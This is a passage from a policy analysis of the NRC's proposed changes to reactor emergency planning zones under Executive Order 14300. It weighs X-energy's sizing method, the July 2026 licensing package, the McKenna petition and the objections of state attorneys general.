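X-energy's limit on how often doses may exceed 1 rem is also close to the 1978 benchmark, and slightly stricter than the 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year that the 1978 figures imply at ten miles. The NRC's guide left open whether to compare this frequency or the probability of exceeding 1 rem after a core melt, and X-energy chose the frequency.

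But a plant could satisfy both limits without a zone even if its accidents would make people at the fence ill. Suppose the accidents have a combined frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year and would give people there 150 rem. The first limit requires no zone because the frequency is below 10⁻⁵, and the second requires none because the dose is below 200 rem. A reviewer could still ask for a zone, because X-energy calls the frequencies guides rather than strict thresholds and applicants must check for cliff-edge effects.

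X-energy also weights design-basis accidents by their estimated frequency, whereas applicants using NuScale's method must always include a standard release. X-energy argues that ignoring frequency would distort the results and misdirect resources. That is reasonable if the estimates are accurate, but NuScale's requirement mainly serves to protect against errors in them.

For earthquakes, X-energy considers ground motion up to 1 g or twice the level expected at the site, whichever is lower. The industry paper that proposed this limit also includes an instruction to assume that weaker equipment fails in whichever way gives the highest dose, but X-energy did not adopt that instruction. X-energy leaves deliberate attacks out of the sizing calculation and, like the NRC staff at Clinch River, relies on studies done after September 2001. The same objection applies to X-energy's method because it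 also lets an applicant leave out a large release if it is rare enough.

### Executive Order 14300 and the July package

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks." The NRC planned 27 rulemakings in response. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) called the 553-page July 2026 package perhaps the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

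The emergency planning changes take up about twenty pages of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Most of the rest deals with construction, quality assurance, licence terms, siting and fuel. The NRC cites three provisions of the order for the package, but none mentions emergency planning, which the agency added as part of its wider review. The NRC expects the whole package to save it and the industry a net $802 million at a 7 percent discount rate, about a hundred times its estimate for the 2023 rule. That total does not show how much of the savings would come from smaller planning zones.

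| Subject | Existing requirement | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Zone for a large light-water reactor | About 10 miles | Generally 2 to 10 miles, or case by case |
| Zone for a reactor below 300 megawatts thermal | Case by case | Site boundary, without extensive analysis |
| Food and water zone for a large reactor | About 50 miles | No zone, but a description of protective actions |
| State and local plans when the zone crosses the fence | Applicant submits them | Applicant describes its coordination with the authorities |
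| First exercise | Within two years before licensing or fuel loading | No fixed period |
| Backup method of warning the public | Required | Depends on the system the state chooses |
| Changes to the emergency plan | Operator checks whether any change makes the plan less effective | Operator makes this check only for the most important functions |

An existing large plant could switch to the 2023 framework by amending its licence, and could later switch back. A plant that kept the older regulations could still get a smaller zone. If that zone ended at the fence, the NRC would decide case by case which of the older requirements still applied.

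### The case for smaller zones around large reactors

In 2023 the NRC justified the new framework partly by the small, slow releases it expected from small and non-light-water reactors. It now points out that the work behind the rule began in 2006 with large reactors in mind, and that basic tasks such as classifying an accident and notifying officials are similar at every plant. Both points are fair, but neither supports a smaller zone, because an accident at a large reactor can endanger people much farther away than one at a small reactor, even if both plants run the same drills.

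The main evidence for smaller zones comes from newer accident studies, especially the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses. For these analyses, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) modelled severe accidents at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. It summarised the results in *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025). Every accident it modelled developed more slowly and released less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated, even if the operators failed to stop it. The NRC thinks these results probably don't support the old assumption that a release could begin within thirty minutes.

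This is a better argument than one based on a low core damage frequency, because the 1978 tests take smaller releases into account. Thompson had no comparable reduction in releases to cite when he reviewed new large-reactor designs in 1997.

However, the studies cover only selected accidents at a few plants and leave out spent fuel pools. The NRC reports that they predict essentially no immediate deaths, but the calculations assumed that people took protective actions, so this result is weak evidence that people need less help taking them. The findings about the size and speed of releases do not depend on that assumption.

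In 2014, the NRC refused to enlarge the zones after Fukushima and concluded that the basis for ten miles was still valid for existing reactors. It repeated this conclusion in July 2025, a year before it proposed zones as small as two miles. The two positions are compatible, since a zone can be adequate and larger than necessary. But a change from ten miles to two would remove 96 percent of the area in which officials plan a prompt response, and at Seabrook the smaller zone would barely reach the nearest beach.

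### A looser use of the 1 rem criterion

The NRC also wants to clarify the role of the 1 rem dose. If an applicant shows that doses outside the plant would stay below 1 rem, it needs no zone. If doses could exceed 1 rem, the zone does not have to extend to the point where they fall below that level. The applicant would also consider how likely the accidents are, how fast they develop and whether protecting people requires prompt action planned in advance. A large plant could therefore have a two-mile zone even if some accidents would give people five miles away more than 1 rem.

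The 1978 task force did something similar when it accepted a 30 percent chance of exceeding the guide doses at ten miles after a core melt. The NRC adds the newer reason that the distance at which a calculated dose falls below 25 rem can vary by kilometres. Around a small reactor, that variation could be larger than the zone.

This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat a calculated boundary as exact, but it does not favour a smaller zone. By the 1.5-power rule, if the release is three times larger than the analyst expected, the distance at which the dose falls to 1 rem increases from one mile to about two. A cautious planner could add a margin. The uncertainty also makes it harder to trust a calculation that puts the dose at the fence just below 1 rem.

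The NRC wants prompt, planned evacuation mainly for places where people could receive doses high enough to harm them soon after. Farther away, where the main concern is a small increase in cancer risk, it would encourage officials to decide on protective actions once they know more about the accident. Emergency plans would have to describe suitable actions both inside and beyond the zone. This would partly address the concern that a small zone leaves officials with no plans to expand if they need to act farther out.

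The agency also writes that the size of a zone "does not change the requirements for emergency planning." This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 framework, which no longer requires public warning systems, evacuation time estimates or exercises with off-site authorities when the zone ends at the site boundary.

The NRC cites recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, in support. The agency recommends two sizes for the zone where authorities act before any significant release: 1.9 to 3.1 miles for reactors above 1,000 megawatts thermal, and 0.3 to 1.9 miles for reactors between 100 and 1,000 megawatts thermal. These distances are close to the lower end of the NRC's range. But the international standards also call for a larger surrounding zone where authorities prepare for other urgent action. The comparison supports more detailed planning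 close to the plant better than it supports having no planning zone farther out.

### Site-boundary zones below 300 megawatts

The 2023 rule required each applicant to show that its design's releases were small, slow or rare enough for a smaller zone. Under the 2026 proposal, the NRC would make a site-boundary zone available to reactors below 300 megawatts thermal based on power alone.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on analyses that assume deliberately pessimistic releases, which suggest a very low risk of doses outside the plant high enough to call for a prompt response. It also cites research that found small and advanced designs would not need extensive zones. However, such designs may still need a zone of half a mile.

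The proposal assumes that a smaller reactor would also release a much smaller fraction of its core's radioactive material. By a rough calculation, if ten miles is right for a 3,000-megawatt reactor and the same fraction escapes, a 300-megawatt reactor would give the same dose at about 2.2 miles. For that dose to occur at a quarter of a mile, the fraction would have to be about 25 times smaller. Good fuel or a deep pool of water may well achieve this, but a limit on power does not ensure that a reactor has either. Commissioner Jeff Baran's 2020 alternative would have allowed a site-boundary zone only for reactors of up to 20 megawatts that also met the dose limit at the fence.

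The NRC's package also proposes a test that would be better suited to setting emergency planning zones. To qualify for simpler studies of a site's earthquakes, floods and other hazards, a developer would have to show that the dose at the edge of the exclusion area would stay below 25 rem even if nothing reduced the consequences of an accident. Reactors that pass would be "Tier 1." A 290-megawatt reactor could apparently fail this test and still have a planning zone that ends at the site boundary. Requiring a similar calculation for planning zones would add little work for developers seeking Tier 1 status, because they have to do it anyway.

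### Exercises, warnings and changes to plans

Most of the other emergency planning changes are smaller. An operator would need to complete the initial exercise only once, even if construction ran late. A company adding a reactor beside an existing one could also count the existing plant's exercise if the two had similar emergency plans. This seems sensible because the same officials would otherwise rehearse nearly the same response twice.

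The change in framework could have a larger effect on regular exercises. An existing plant that switched to the 2023 rule could ask to hold off-site exercises less often than every two years, and would not have to hold them at all if its emergency planning zone shrank to the site boundary.

Most plants warn the public with fixed sirens and send out vehicles with loudspeakers as a backup. A federal system can now send the same warning to mobile phones, radio, television and weather radios at once, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that a system with several parallel methods needs no designated backup. That is probably true in an ordinary emergency, but after a storm or earthquake, one power cut could disable several of these methods, and the vehicles would still be useful.

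Operators would also no longer have to check between censuses whether population growth had made their evacuation time estimates outdated. The NRC thinks the analyses done after each census already show how growth would affect the estimates. The agency would also drop the required review of the emergency programme by people who do not run it, because its inspectors already oversee the programme. Operators would still have to review their working relationship with state and local authorities every year.

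Currently, an operator must check whether a change to its emergency plan would make the plan less effective and, if so, get the NRC's approval first. Under the proposal, it would make this check only for changes to the most important functions, including classifying and assessing an accident, notifying officials, recommending protective action, and providing enough staff and facilities. Other changes would only have to leave the plan in compliance with the regulations. An operator could presumably reduce training that exceeds the required minimum without NRC approval. The proposal focuses reviews on the right functions, although training also affects how well people perform them.

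Applicants for construction permits would no longer submit preliminary emergency plans. Officials could therefore learn what a developer expected of them later in the process, after the company had committed money to the site. Losing the plans themselves may matter little, because the NRC found that they were often little more than an outline.

### The petition for actions that do more good than harm

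The NRC also supports smaller zones by pointing out that evacuation can be dangerous. In June 2020, Thomas McKenna petitioned the agency to require that protective actions in the most serious class of emergency do more good than harm. He argued that the agency's guidance ignored the health effects of moving people and relied on analysis, some of it more than forty years old.

McKenna estimated that in a representative accident, displacement under NRC guidance might kill 12 times as many members of the public as radiation would. For elderly people in care homes, he put the ratio at 15. He also estimated that relocating the general public when projected doses exceeded the protective action guides would cause 24 to 600 times as many deaths as the radiation deaths it prevented.

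That range is wide, so the estimate is uncertain, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed with part of the argument. A 2021 NRC study supported the claim that prolonged displacement increases deaths among vulnerable people and may kill more people than the radiation. The agency did not accept that following its guidance would lead to excessive evacuation. The Nuclear Energy Institute broadly supported the petition, while the campaign group Beyond Nuclear opposed it. In December 2023 the NRC's chair, Christopher Hanson, voted to approve the staff's paper on the petition (Hanson 2023, *Chair Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0083*). In July 2025 the NRC closed the petition and said it would consider the issues in its rulemaking.

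The July 2026 proposal uses similar reasoning to argue that authorities should reserve immediate, precautionary evacuation for the worst accidents. That fits the evidence from Fukushima, where frail people died after badly organised evacuations. But McKenna had also asked for tools to help officials and the public weigh radiation against the harm of evacuating, and providing them would require more preparation.

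Zone size governs decisions in the first hours of an accident, so it has only a limited effect on prolonged displacement, the harm that most concerned the NRC.

In its reply to the petition, the NRC also called emergency preparedness "an independent layer of defense-in-depth" and wrote that its planning basis kept plans effective "regardless of the accident probability." Baran had made a similar argument against the small-reactor rule. This argument is difficult to apply to a method like X-energy's, in which the estimated frequency of accidents can determine whether there is any off-site zone.

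### Reactors closer to towns, and Parts 53 and 57

The NRC would still prefer sites with few people nearby, but would allow a reactor in a more populated area, or even inside a town of more than about 25,000 residents, if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. One benefit the NRC mentions is reusing equipment and connections at a retired fossil-fuel plant. The agency has not yet written the guidance for these assessments.

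The two proposals reinforce each other, since a smaller zone makes a populated site easier to license. In and around a town with 5,000 people per square mile, a two-mile zone would contain about 63,000 people, as many as a ten-mile zone in countryside with 200 people per square mile. If the town's density continued out to ten miles, another 1.5 million people would live between two and ten miles from the reactor. An accident that reached beyond the zone would therefore affect far more people than at a rural site. A site assessment should include such accidents even if the zone calculation leaves them out.

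Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, codified in April 2026, is a licensing framework for reactors of any technology. It already allows similar flexibility in choosing a site. For emergency planning, an operator licensed under Part 53 must follow either the 2023 framework or the older standards. The July package would change Part 53's zone provisions to match those proposed for other reactors.

By June 2026 the NRC had also proposed Part 57, a licensing framework for microreactors and other reactors whose accidents would have limited consequences. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes new nuclear energy, says the executive order and a 2024 law prompted the proposal, which is meant to let the agency license many similar reactors quickly. Developers may not need Part 57 to get a small zone. Microreactors are generally well below 300 megawatts thermal, so under the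 July package they could have a site-boundary zone if licensed under the other frameworks.

### Support for the changes

The NRC says the proposal would allow planning zones tailored to each facility's design. The strongest practical argument for this is that companies would need fewer exemptions, since TVA had to request 25 for its site-boundary plan at Clinch River. Supporters can also fairly argue that a large plant should not have to keep a distance based on release estimates from 1975 if better estimates show that less radioactive material would escape.

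The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supported the earlier small-reactor rule because it expected advanced reactors to have fewer accidents than conventional ones and "much lower impacts if incidents do occur" (Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2022)). That reasoning doesn't extend to existing large reactors, so their owners need to rely on the newer studies.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally favours faster licensing, was more guarded about the 2026 package. In its *Request for an Extension of Comment Period* (2026), it asked for another 30 days because the proposal was so long and important. According to McGuire's summary of its later comment, the alliance said the NRC should avoid contradictions between overlapping rules and keep "guardrails" to protect health and the environment.

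### The attorneys general's objections

In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), Illinois, California and nine other states asked the NRC to withdraw the whole package. Illinois, which has 11 operating reactors, more than any other state, said it supported modern regulation and continued nuclear development.

The states' main objection to the emergency planning changes concerns the plans that state and local governments write. Applicants whose emergency planning zones extend past the site boundary must currently submit these plans, which the states describe as binding agreements about who does what. Under the proposal, applicants would instead consult the authorities and describe the extent of that consultation. The states fear this would leave them without agreed arrangements for radiation monitoring, communications, exercises and training. They also expect that local taxpayers would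 have to pay for preparations that plant operators now support.

The states called data-driven, risk-based planning valuable, but wanted public hearings, access to the modelling and a say for the affected governments. They did not challenge the accident studies or argue that every plant needs a ten-mile zone. Their demands are reasonable, especially because officials may have to carry out a plan they had no part in drawing up. The NRC's own staff said in 1997 that other agencies would need to accept any change.

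The proposal already gives the states part of what they want, because an existing plant could ask the NRC for a different zone only after the relevant state, local and tribal authorities had agreed to it. At Seabrook, for example, the owner would presumably need Massachusetts to agree before it could seek a two-mile zone. The NRC describes no similar condition for a new plant, or for an existing plant that keeps its zone but switches to the 2023 framework. A governor in Michael Dukakis's position could therefore stop an existing plant from shrinking its zone, but could not delay a new plant by refusing to submit a plan.

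The states also object to building reactors in more populated areas. They argue that the NRC has not defined the "societal" risks and benefits that an assessment would compare, and that officials could use the promise of jobs to justify putting reactors in poorer communities. Without those definitions, it is hard to tell whether the assessment would prevent that.

Most of their other complaints are not about emergency zones. They oppose longer licence renewals, less direct oversight of suppliers, and letting companies build more of a plant before the NRC reviews it. They also object to the 45-day comment period on the July package. The NRC allowed 120 days for the proposed Part 53, but refused every request for more time on this package. The short comment period is a fair criticism of the process, but it does not show that any particular zone would be too small.

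The comment period ended on 31 August 2026. On 22 October the NRC finalised a different rule, which lets applicants use test data from reactors built under Department of Energy and military programmes. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations finalised under the executive order, so the July package was still a proposal then. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, which covers the agency's August meetings on the package, gives December 2026 as the expected date for a final rule.
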